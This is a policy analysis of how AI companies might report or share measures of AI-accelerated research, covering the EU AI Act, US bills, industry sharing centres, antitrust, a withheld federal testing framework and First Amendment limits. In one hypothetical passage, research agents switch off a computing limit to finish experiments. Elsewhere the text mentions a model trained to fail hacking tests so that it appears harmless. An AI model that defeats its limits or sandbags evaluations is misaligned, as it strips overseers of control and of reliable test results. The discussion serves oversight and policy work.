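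The report describes how the company trained the model, what the model can do, and why the company considers the risks acceptable. It also covers how the company uses the model, including to develop other models. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that companies should consider when identifying risks. Larkfield would therefore probably have to tell the AI Office that its agents do much of its research. It wouldn't necessarily have to say how much they speed it up, and the Code doesn't require it to hand over 5,000 task ratings.

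Timing is a bigger problem. Companies update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if they have reason to doubt earlier conclusions about risk. But the AI Act does not apply to research and development on a model before it goes on the market. If an unreleased model caused Larkfield's jump to 2.5, the AI Office might not learn of the jump until Larkfield was ready to sell that model.

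Under Article 91, the Commission could also demand the task ratings if it needed them to check Larkfield's compliance with its systemic-risk duties, but it would have to state the legal basis and purpose of the request. A panel of independent scientific experts can also prompt a request when it needs information for its own work. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violations such as giving it misleading information.

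Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the act to keep what they learn confidential. It protects trade secrets and source code, as well as public and national security interests. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. They can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. Like the state laws, Article 78 puts the duty of confidentiality on the recipient, so Larkfield could publish everything it had sent to the Commission.

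OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to both the AI Office and the public, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. That is better than California's experience under SB 53, although the fact that a company disclosed an incident doesn't prove that the law required it to.

### Federal reporting proposals

The federal government came close to setting up a regular reporting system in 2024. That January it privately questioned AI developers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President collect information about industries important to national defense. In September the Commerce Department proposed making this reporting quarterly. Companies planning to train very large models would have answered questions about their training plans, security and safety tests.

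The act's confidentiality clause would have protected the answers. If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish its information unless the President determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of national defense. Commerce could have asked about research acceleration in follow-up questions, though the proposal didn't focus on it. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, and Commerce never finalized the rule.

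*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the Institute for Progress report that favored publication, describes two newer bills that deal with internal models. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require confidential reports to the Commerce Department summarizing catastrophic risks from internal use. It would therefore leave Larkfield with much the same choice about its speed-up as SB 53 does.

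The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced a month earlier, refers directly to research acceleration. It would require a report about an internal model that "when unprompted" has shown it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. If "unprompted" means that nobody assigned the research, a company could triple its pace of research without having to report anything. Larkfield's agents, for example, work on research because employees tell them to, and even at AL4 ("leads") in Anthropic's index, a person supplies a high-level prompt. Congress should drop the condition or say that it covers agents that plan most of an assigned task themselves.

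OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a more direct approach. Developers would share "appropriate" measurements of recursive self-improvement, its term for AI accelerating AI development, with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically check the measurements and send CAISI their findings. The public would get reports on how each company tracks its progress, with redactions to protect security and proprietary information. The federal system would replace state laws on the same risks.

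Larkfield's headline measure would therefore reach CAISI, and assessors would presumably need at least some supporting data to check it. No law in force requires that much. Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), in a markup of *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* for the Institute for Security and Technology, objects that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, and that CAISI would develop the methods with the companies it was measuring. Companies would also choose their own redactions, and the annual audits wouldn't test whether the reports were complete. She wants companies to file an unredacted version with a regulator, and someone to settle disputes over the redactions.

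Her most serious concern is that Congress could cancel the state laws in a day, while CAISI might need years to develop its methods and certify assessors. Meanwhile, California would lose its summaries and the federal government would have nothing to replace them. Congress could avoid this by keeping state laws in force until CAISI had received and checked its first round of reports.

Khan seems to go too far in arguing that a duty to monitor self-improvement can't bind anyone until an accepted measure exists. Congress could require Larkfield to report the share of tasks led by AI, its definition of "led" and a sample of its ratings, even if every developer used a different definition. CAISI couldn't rank the companies, but it could see if Larkfield's own figure doubled.

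Fist and colleagues would let companies decide whether to share progress measures, with employees and industry bodies encouraging them to. Besides a headline measure, their list includes how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI instead of people, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones.

Some of the items Fist and colleagues want published are close to technical methods, such as how to divide computing power between stages of training and how much capability a company gains by scaling up reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Publishing these would do little harm if the leading Chinese companies already understand them, as they assume. But they also acknowledge that outsiders understand the scaling of reinforcement learning poorly, and a weaker foreign developer could be among them.

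The voluntary part also conflicts with one of their criteria, that policies shouldn't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies. A developer that publishes an alarming figure invites scrutiny, while a competitor with a worse figure can avoid it by publishing nothing. Larkfield could announce a speed-up of 1.4 one quarter and publish nothing when it reached 2.5.

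## Information sharing and analysis centers

A company that doesn't want to publish an alarming figure might still share it privately with its peers. Banks, hospitals and power companies already share news of cyberattacks this way, through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs). An ISAC, which usually serves one industry, collects warnings from its members and passes them on in confidence. Six large AI companies have a similar agreement.

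These arrangements work well for warnings about an outside attacker. A warning that Larkfield's own research has doubled in speed is harder to share, because rivals could profit from it and antitrust law may forbid the companies from agreeing on the safest response.

### How a warning travels

Suppose criminals email a bank's staff a fake invoice that installs spyware. The bank belongs to its industry's center, so it has passed vetting, paid dues and signed a confidentiality agreement. It sends the center the email, the spyware and the internet address it contacts. If the bank wants to stay anonymous, the center's staff remove its name and other clues, such as the names of the employees who got the email. Analysts compare the report with others, work out how the spyware operates and send an alert. Other banks can then block the address before the criminals reach them.

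Each alert carries a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of sharing rules maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams. The sender chooses the label and can relax it later.

| Label | Who may see the information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who receive it directly | The name of the bank under attack |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need it | An unfixed flaw in members' own software |
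| AMBER | Those people, and the organization's clients who need it | A flaw that clients must also guard against |
| GREEN | The wider security community, but not through public channels | How the fake invoices work |
| CLEAR | Anyone | Advice to confirm invoices by telephone |

The protocol isn't a law, but a member that ignores a label may lose its membership, or face a lawsuit if it broke its confidentiality agreement. The labels bind only recipients, so the bank can still tell a newspaper about the attack.

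### Legal protection for sharing

In May 1998, President Clinton's Presidential Decision Directive 63 encouraged industries to set up information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs). Private companies owned much of the infrastructure the government wanted to protect, and officials often couldn't see attacks on it. The directive left the design to industry but suggested that a center could gather information, "sanitize" it and distribute it to companies and the government. It offered the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a partial model. Financial companies opened their center, FS-ISAC, in 1999.

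The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 established the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) program because companies feared that information they gave the government might become public through a Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) request or a lawsuit. Under the program, a company voluntarily sends the Department of Homeland Security information about the security of critical infrastructure and asks for protection. If the information qualifies, the department can't release it under FOIA, and nobody can use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. Federal employees who knowingly leak it can go to prison, but the company can still publish its own copy.

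PCII would suit a description of weak points in a power grid. It probably wouldn't cover Larkfield's research speed, which isn't information about the security of any infrastructure.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators", such as a malicious internet address, or defensive measures with each other. If a company follows the act's rules, which include removing irrelevant personal information, the act protects it from lawsuits over the sharing and exempts the sharing from antitrust law. The act also protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules, as CNA explained in *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Larkfield would get none of these protections for sharing a figure for research speed, because that isn't a cyber threat indicator.

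As of late November 2026, the act is set to expire on December 11. It originally ran to September 30, 2025. It lapsed during that fall's government shutdown and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The House has passed a defense bill that would renew it through 2035, and 35 business associations want Congress to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Companies therefore have to plan for the possibility that the act's protections could end within weeks, even for sharing information about ordinary cyber threats.

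### What sharing has achieved

In September 2012, attackers began flooding American banks' websites with traffic to knock them offline. After Bank of America's and JPMorgan Chase's sites had trouble, FS-ISAC, the financial sector's information sharing center, raised its threat level to "high" and warned its members. Wells Fargo, U.S. Bank and PNC came under attack the following week. The attacks continued into 2013, and banks exchanged technical details about them so that those hit later could start with defenses others had tried. Some customers still couldn't reach their banks' sites, and nobody can say how much worse the disruption would have been without the warnings.

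The government's own system has a poorer record. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs Automated Indicator Sharing, which lets computers exchange threat indicators automatically. In 2024 the Homeland Security inspector general reported that participation had fallen and that the number of indicators shared dropped 93 percent between 2020 and 2022. CISA attributed the drop largely to one federal agency that stopped contributing because of security concerns. The inspector general also found that CISA had no adequate plan for recruiting and keeping contributors.

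These figures show how much a voluntary system can depend on one large contributor. An AI center with six or seven members would have this weakness from the start. The figures don't show that the private centers were also failing, and a few useful warnings can help more than millions of stale addresses.

Mitch and colleagues rate voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government "low" both for the security it would achieve and for the likelihood that companies would comply, though it would burden companies the least.

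### The planned AI center and its competitors

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC. The Department of Homeland Security would set it up with the Office of the National Cyber Director and CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center. It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an infrastructure sector, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

In February 2026, CISA official Nick Andersen said the plan for an AI information-sharing center was still "a pre-decisional memo", according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He gave no launch date and said officials wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. The center doesn't appear to have opened since. If it does open, it would share information about security threats, and a company's pace of research isn't obviously a security threat.

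Other channels have appeared in the meantime. The administration created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks reports of software flaws found by AI, removes duplicates and helps get the flaws fixed. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* lists the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as Gold Eagle's managers. In August a group of more than 120 technology organizations proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), where companies would confidentially report their own AI incidents and near misses. No single vendor could control its findings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.

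The closest existing arrangement for Larkfield belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Forum described in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

- flaws in AI models, such as jailbreaks;
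- threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model;
- "capabilities of concern", which could cause large-scale harm.

The third category includes "model autonomy", so it could cover some evidence about AI agents that do research. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing their models or improving safeguards, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

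Forum members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum says the sharing has led to concrete safety improvements, which is plausible because a company can test a rival's jailbreak on its own model the same day. But the Forum hasn't given examples detailed enough for an outsider to check, and its members have an interest in showing that voluntary sharing works.

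### Larkfield's research doubles in speed

Suppose Larkfield joins the Forum as its seventh member. Over the next quarter, its estimated research speed-up rises from 1.4 to 2.8 times. Its safety team drafts this warning:

> Our research speed-up doubled this quarter, and we did not change how we define it. Agents now run most experiments overnight with nobody watching. Reviewers check 20 percent of the agents' code changes, down from 60 percent. In two cases, agents switched off a limit on computing power to finish an experiment. We have stopped overnight runs until we fix this.

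Larkfield would send it to the Forum's staff, who could remove the company's name before passing it to the other six members. The last two sentences would help those members most. Each member could check whether its own agents can switch off the same kind of limit, and could pause overnight runs while it checked. The falling review rate might prompt members to check their own review rates.

They can do much less with the first sentence. A bank can block a malicious address, but a company can't change a setting to protect itself from a competitor's faster research. It could prepare for more capable models or slow its own work, but it could also decide it needs to catch up. The Forum's limits on use wouldn't reliably prevent that. Staff can keep a jailbreak from a product team, but an executive who has read that a rival doubled its research speed can't forget it when setting next year's computing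 budget.

The speed-up figure may not even qualify for sharing. An agent's ability to work for days without help is a model capability, while the company's overall speed also depends on its staff, computing power and management. Larkfield could reasonably send the two incidents and leave out the figure.

Removing Larkfield's name from the warning would do little to hide who sent it. Each recipient knows that it didn't send the warning itself, which leaves six candidates, and recent product releases or chip purchases might narrow them to two. A bank that sends an anonymous warning can hide among thousands of financial companies. SAFE would have far more members than the Forum, but that wouldn't help Larkfield much, because only a few of them could plausibly have sent this message.

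Larkfield's lawyers would see other risks because the warning describes the company's own conduct, whereas a bank reporting spyware is usually describing someone else's crime. A regulator or plaintiff could later use the warning as evidence that Larkfield knew its agents were evading controls. It might also help show when New York's 72-hour reporting period began. The Forum warns that companies will share less if participation exposes them to reporting duties.

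The usual reward for sharing is also weaker. A bank has reason to warn others because it may soon need a warning from them. If Larkfield is ahead of its competitors, it would give away the most by sharing and might learn the least. It may still want them to fix a dangerous flaw, since an accident at one company could bring public anger and new rules for all of them, but that doesn't give it a reason to share the speed-up.

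### What competitors may discuss

Antitrust law is a stronger reason for caution. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as agreements to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal without weighing their possible benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which compares the benefits with the harm to competition. An agreement to slow AI development could count as a restriction on output, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. If a court agreed, a safety motive probably wouldn't make the agreement legal.

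Exchanging information can be illegal even without an agreement to slow down. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled against makers of cardboard boxes who had given each other recent prices on request, in a market that a few sellers dominated. Larkfield's research speed isn't a price, but it could help rivals predict when its next model will arrive. Consider four messages that Larkfield might send:

- "Our agents switched off a computing limit in this way." This resembles an ordinary cyber warning and carries little antitrust risk.
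- "Our research speed doubled last quarter." This is riskier, because it is recent, detailed and useful for planning against Larkfield.
- "We will delay our next model until March." This reveals a future competitive decision.
- "We will delay ours if you delay yours." This proposes the kind of agreement that could be illegal however good the reason.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The 2015 act then exempted such sharing from antitrust law, but it expressly doesn't permit exchanges about future competitive planning, so companies can't put a release schedule in a cyber warning and claim the act's protection.

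The problem became urgent in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to pace their development. He acknowledged that some coordination might need government mediation or antitrust waivers. AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The complaint doesn't prove that there was an agreement, but a lawyer who read it would be unlikely to encourage Larkfield to start sending rivals its quarterly figures.

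Officials have so far resisted a special antitrust exemption. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson, quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." His concern is reasonable, because established companies could use a joint safety rule to hold back a newcomer. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that real safety cooperation needs no exemption because the law already allows it.

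That seems right for jailbreaks and control failures. It is less reassuring about research speed, where the same number is both safety information and competitive information. The Justice Department could help by issuing guidance or by reviewing a proposed sharing system in advance. But guidance limits only the agencies' own enforcement, according to Mondaq, so private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue.

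### Keeping the figure away from rivals

An independent body could pass warnings between companies without revealing their sensitive figures. Larkfield and its competitors would each report their research speed, review rates and control failures to this body, which would tell the other companies only about the failures and how to test for them. It couldn't safely send them an industry average, because with so few members, each could use the average to work out too much about the others.

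Aviation offers some evidence that people will report their own mistakes if the system protects them. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have sent confidential accounts of near misses to NASA, which removes their names and publishes the lessons. NASA doesn't regulate pilots, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. A reporting system for AI developers could also separate the analyst from the regulator. But thousands of pilots fly similar planes, so their reports are harder to trace than an AI developer's would be, and a pilot doesn't lose a commercial advantage by admitting that she misread an instrument.

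Larkfield could instead tell only the government. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director says many AI developers already have voluntary channels to federal agencies, including CAISI. He wants policymakers to strengthen these channels before building new ones, and to clarify when the public could obtain the information companies send. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues instead for a new AI threat fusion center.

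A government-only channel would keep the speed-up figure from competitors and avoid most of the antitrust risk, as long as officials didn't pass one company's plans to another. FOIA's Exemption 4 would probably protect the figure if Larkfield had kept it private. CAISI could also compare reports from several companies and notice a sharp rise that no single company could see.

But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, and Larkfield might worry that reporting a doubled research speed would prompt a letter like the one Anthropic received in June. Congress could forbid officials to use a voluntary report as the basis for penalties, as the 2015 act does for many cyber reports, but it could hardly ask them to ignore evidence of an immediate danger. Because reporting would be voluntary, a company that feared the government's response could still say nothing, and CAISI might never learn that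 there was anything to report.

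## The unpublished federal framework for testing frontier models

AI companies already show the government some of their work in confidence. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, a developer can voluntarily give federal agencies early access to its most powerful models. Officials finished the rules for this access by the start of August but declined to publish them. The order makes some of the testing classified but contains no statement that the rules are classified. The government withheld the rules for almost three months without publicly claiming any formal control over them.

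### What the order sets up

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) mostly concerns the risk that AI models will find and exploit software flaws. It gave agencies 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" that measures models' hacking abilities and determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting other officials.

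Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can let the government use the model for up to 30 days and help officials choose "trusted partners" who also get early access. The order counts the 30 days back from the date the developer plans to give the model to those partners, so the public may wait longer. News reports often say instead that the 30 days come before public release.

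The order says it doesn't authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department's export order led Anthropic to switch off two models, so a developer may not feel entirely free to refuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress examine how that episode affects companies' compliance.

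The order contains no request for information about how fast a company's research is going. However, the Congressional Research Service warns that participants could face more probing questions about a model's architecture and training data. If Larkfield took part, its answers might reveal some of its technical method. Under the order, confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements should apply when the government gets access to a model. These would bind the recipient. But the requirements are supposed to be in the unpublished framework, so outsiders can't tell how strong they are or whether they also limit what Larkfield may say.

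### Which parts are classified

On August 3, a White House official told reporters that the framework was complete. The official said that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three people familiar with the discussions who said there was no plan to publish the framework. The order doesn't require publication.

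| Item | Status |
|---|---|
| Tests of hacking ability | Classified under the order, though officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Threshold for a covered model | The order makes the process for setting it classified; Axios reports that the threshold is classified too |
| Text of the framework | The order doesn't call it classified, and the official implied in August that it wasn't; in October the government invoked FOIA's exemption for classified information |
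| Names of trusted partners | The order doesn't call them classified; in October the government invoked the same exemption |
| Results of reviews, and which companies took part | The order doesn't address publication |

### Who has seen it

Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline. Semafor reported that these three companies and Meta had still not seen details of the framework when officials prepared to brief the industry on August 4. Both reports could be true if the final version differed from the draft.

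The guests at that briefing included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Companies that weren't invited learned little about the reviews, and people in the industry told Semafor that these companies might not take part as a result. One of the few rules to become public, that models with openly available weights are exempt for now, came out because someone described the meeting to a reporter. Officials had also said that they might extend the framework to those models (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*).

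OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model for review and found the process "productive". Google said in July, before the framework was finished, that it had given the government early access to a cybersecurity model. But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* points out that neither the companies nor the government must release the results, or even say that a review took place. The public at least knows when examiners have visited a bank, but if a developer releases a powerful model without mentioning a review, an outsider can't tell whether the developer skipped it or got a bad result.

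### The case for secrecy

The White House didn't answer when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private. A Semafor column partly defends the secrecy. It argues that the reviews are mainly useful for giving the government a head start on new models, which could help with both cyberattacks and cyberdefense, and that officials would want to keep that advantage private anyway. But the column concedes that a wholly secret process doesn't inspire confidence.

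Some details of the framework could help an attacker. A hostile developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to fail them and so appear harmless. A list of trusted partners would show thieves which organizations had access to an unreleased model, some of which probably have weaker security than the company that built it. The framework may also describe how agencies protect the models they receive, which would help an intruder.

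These are good reasons to withhold the tests, the list and perhaps a few paragraphs of the framework, but not to keep the public from knowing how long a review may last, who makes the decision, or what a developer can do if it disagrees.

### What the critics want published

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. The group's Tim Harper told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. His point holds even if the tests are sensitive, because a legal argument about what agencies may ask of a company wouldn't help anyone break into a computer.

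In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, published in Tech Policy Press, governance consultant De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable and that some technical detail should be classified. She asks what makes a model covered, how long review can last, who gets early access, how a developer can appeal, and what the public will learn. She wants developers to be able to release a model when the review period ends unless officials invoke a specific legal power to stop it. She also wants yearly unclassified statistics on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took, and what it decided. She notes, however, that days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models.

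De Mooy cites export control as a precedent. For decades, the government published the encryption key lengths and computer speeds that triggered its rules but kept its assessment methods classified. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because a company can count the bits in a key without knowing how the NSA would attack it, while a score for hacking ability means little without the test that produced it. Officials could still publish a rough description, such as "can break into well-defended networks without human help", and keep the test questions secret. De Mooy also suggests a public threshold based on computing power as a first screen, though she acknowledges that later training can make a model more capable without pushing it over the threshold.

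In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare in mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to allies with their own testing programs. Conner's title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, which is hard to confirm or refute while outsiders cannot read the terms for companies that refuse to take part.

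### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

On August 7 Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over executive power, filed a FOIA request with the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, BIS and the Treasury. It sued them in federal court in Washington on September 1. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) says the group is not seeking classified information, which includes the tests and coverage thresholds. The group wants the text of the framework, the names of participants, the terms on which they take part, and the legal authority for both the framework and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse for software flaws.

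The group also asked for a preliminary injunction ordering the agencies to process its request quickly. It argued that the records would lose their value within weeks, because each new model might go through review before anyone could question the rules. Congress also had to decide whether to renew the cyber information-sharing law whose protections the administration says Gold Eagle needs.

In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed the request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes an agreement between the two sides that month. On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none. It supplied a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and gives the legal reason for withholding it. The table is based on the summary in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All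 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

| Record | Pages | Date in 2026 | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 is the surprising claim, because it covers only properly classified information. The government wrote in its letter that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security", but "grave damage" isn't the standard for any of the three classification levels. The official who spoke in August may have been careless, the framework may contain some classified passages, or someone may have classified it later. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a document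 after receiving a FOIA request for it, but only one document at a time and under the direction of the agency's head, deputy head or a designated senior official.

If the whole framework was already classified on August 4, everyone who saw it at the industry briefing needed a security clearance, as did the lab employees who received the 28 messages. The judge has good reason to ask about this, although AI companies employ some people with clearances and officials could have left the secret parts out of the briefing.

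The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for its Exemption 3 claim. But rules the government wrote itself don't seem to be threat indicators or defensive measures.

Exemption 5 protects internal deliberations and legal advice, among other things, and typically covers documents such as an unsigned draft of an executive order. The exemption is a weaker basis for withholding a finished framework that officials have already discussed with outside companies, although the government also invokes the separate presidential communications privilege. The government cites the draft order as its record on the legal authority for the framework and Gold Eagle. If the exemption holds, the requester will not learn from this request what that authority is.

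Exemption 4, which covers confidential business information, may be the strongest ground for withholding the messages. The government says it drew the trusted partners from customer lists that companies gave it in confidence. Those lists are probably sensitive, but withholding the partners' names also prevents anyone from checking whether officials favored particular companies.

FOIA requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, and the government says the 60 pages contain none. A judge can read the documents privately to check that claim. But judges usually defer to officials on whether a disclosure would harm national security, so Protect Democracy could win on the other exemptions and still lose on Exemption 1.

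Neither the framework nor any ruling on the exemptions had become public by early December 2026. The White House did publish some details of a separate voluntary accord on AI companies' internal controls. On December 3 it announced that the six signatories would hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

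### Secrecy without a marking

Between August 3 and October 30, anyone who wanted to contest the secrecy had little to argue against. If officials had said the framework was classified, there should have been a responsible official and a date or event for declassification, and an outsider could usually have requested a review. A CUI marking would have required a legal basis and the name of the responsible agency, but an anonymous official can decline to "broadcast" a document without any of these.

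Agencies leave most of their paperwork unpublished, and requiring them to mark every draft and email would benefit nobody. The framework is different because it affects outsiders, including companies that must decide whether to submit a model and customers who may have to wait for the model.

Protect Democracy had to sue, but twelve weeks after its FOIA request it had written legal grounds for the withholding that it could challenge, along with the framework's title, length and date. The government's index also showed that officials had begun telling labs about trusted partners by June 25, five weeks before they finished the framework.

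Suppose Larkfield submits a model, and officials who test it conclude that the company's research is running 2.5 times as fast as it would without AI, not 1.4 times as Larkfield has announced. The officials could keep the assessment unpublished without marking it. A reporter could request it under FOIA, but only if she suspected it existed, and neither Larkfield nor the government would have to disclose the review.

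## The First Amendment and information that companies generate themselves

Suppose government testers tell Larkfield that they put its research speed-up at 2.5, and Larkfield wants to publish that figure beside its own estimate of 1.4. A court might treat the two numbers differently because Larkfield calculated 1.4 from its own records but got 2.5 from the government, perhaps after promising to keep it private. Under the First Amendment, the government can restrict information it shares in confidence much more easily than information the speaker already had.

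The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make companies speak. A law that forced Larkfield to publish its speed-up would need a justification, though often a weaker one than a law that forced the company to keep it secret would need.

### Prior restraint and the levels of scrutiny

A prior restraint stops people from speaking in advance, usually through a court order or a licensing requirement. Courts distrust it more than punishment after publication because the public never sees the material and can't judge whether the censor was right. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court threw out an order that had shut down a Minneapolis newspaper, but it accepted that the government could stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

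In 1971 the government tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and lost 6 to 3 in the Supreme Court. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he couldn't say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Only one other justice joined his opinion, but lower courts and scholars have treated those words as the test.

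Many speech laws don't involve a prior restraint. For these laws, judges choose a level of scrutiny, which determines how good a reason the government needs. The last three rows of the table follow Sokhansanj and Arnold's *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026).

| Standard | When it usually applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Prior restraint | Orders and licensing rules that block speech in advance | In security cases, something close to Stewart's test |
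| Strict scrutiny | Laws that single out speech for its content | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | A substantial interest, and a law that directly advances it without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review | Required disclosures in commercial speech | That the disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome |

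Intermediate scrutiny also applies to laws aimed at something other than the message, such as limits on loudspeakers at night.

Commercial speech mainly means advertising and other speech closely tied to a sale. A company can make money from its speech and still have full protection, as newspapers do. If Larkfield wrote "our research runs 1.4 times as fast" in an advertisement for its coding agents, that would probably be commercial speech, which the government could ban if it was misleading. The same sentence in a research report would probably get full protection.

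### Where the speaker got the information

Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had agreed to let the agency review anything he wrote about it. In 1977 he published a book on the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government didn't claim that the book contained classified information, but in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court let the government take his profits. The justices relied mainly on his agreement, although they suggested in a footnote that the CIA could have imposed reasonable limits even without an agreement.

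The government can sometimes restrict what people publish even if they never promised secrecy. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the leader of a small religious group had sued a newspaper for defamation. The judge ordered the group to give the newspaper information about its donors and members, but barred the newspaper from publishing what it learned this way. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the ban on publication, noting that the newspaper had the information only because of the trial court's procedures and could still publish the same facts if it found them elsewhere.

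*Butterworth v. Smith* (1990) is the better precedent for Larkfield. A Florida reporter testified to a grand jury about suspected wrongdoing by local officials, and state law barred witnesses from ever revealing their testimony. The Supreme Court unanimously held that once the grand jury's term had ended, Florida couldn't stop him from publishing what he had known before he testified. If Larkfield filed its quarterly report with an agency, it could argue that filing a copy didn't turn its own knowledge into a government secret. Justice Antonin Scalia added that what a witness learns inside the grand jury room raises a different issue. By that logic, an agency has more power to stop Larkfield from repeating the agency's questions than from repeating Larkfield's answers.

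In a later case, Twitter sought in 2014 to publish exactly how many national security demands for user data it had received. The FBI objected that exact figures would help foreign adversaries work out which services it was watching. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit ruled for the government even under strict scrutiny, so a summary figure can be sensitive enough to restrict. But Twitter knew the number only because the government had sent it the demands, whereas Larkfield's speed-up comes from its own work. Federal law also still let Twitter publish broad ranges.

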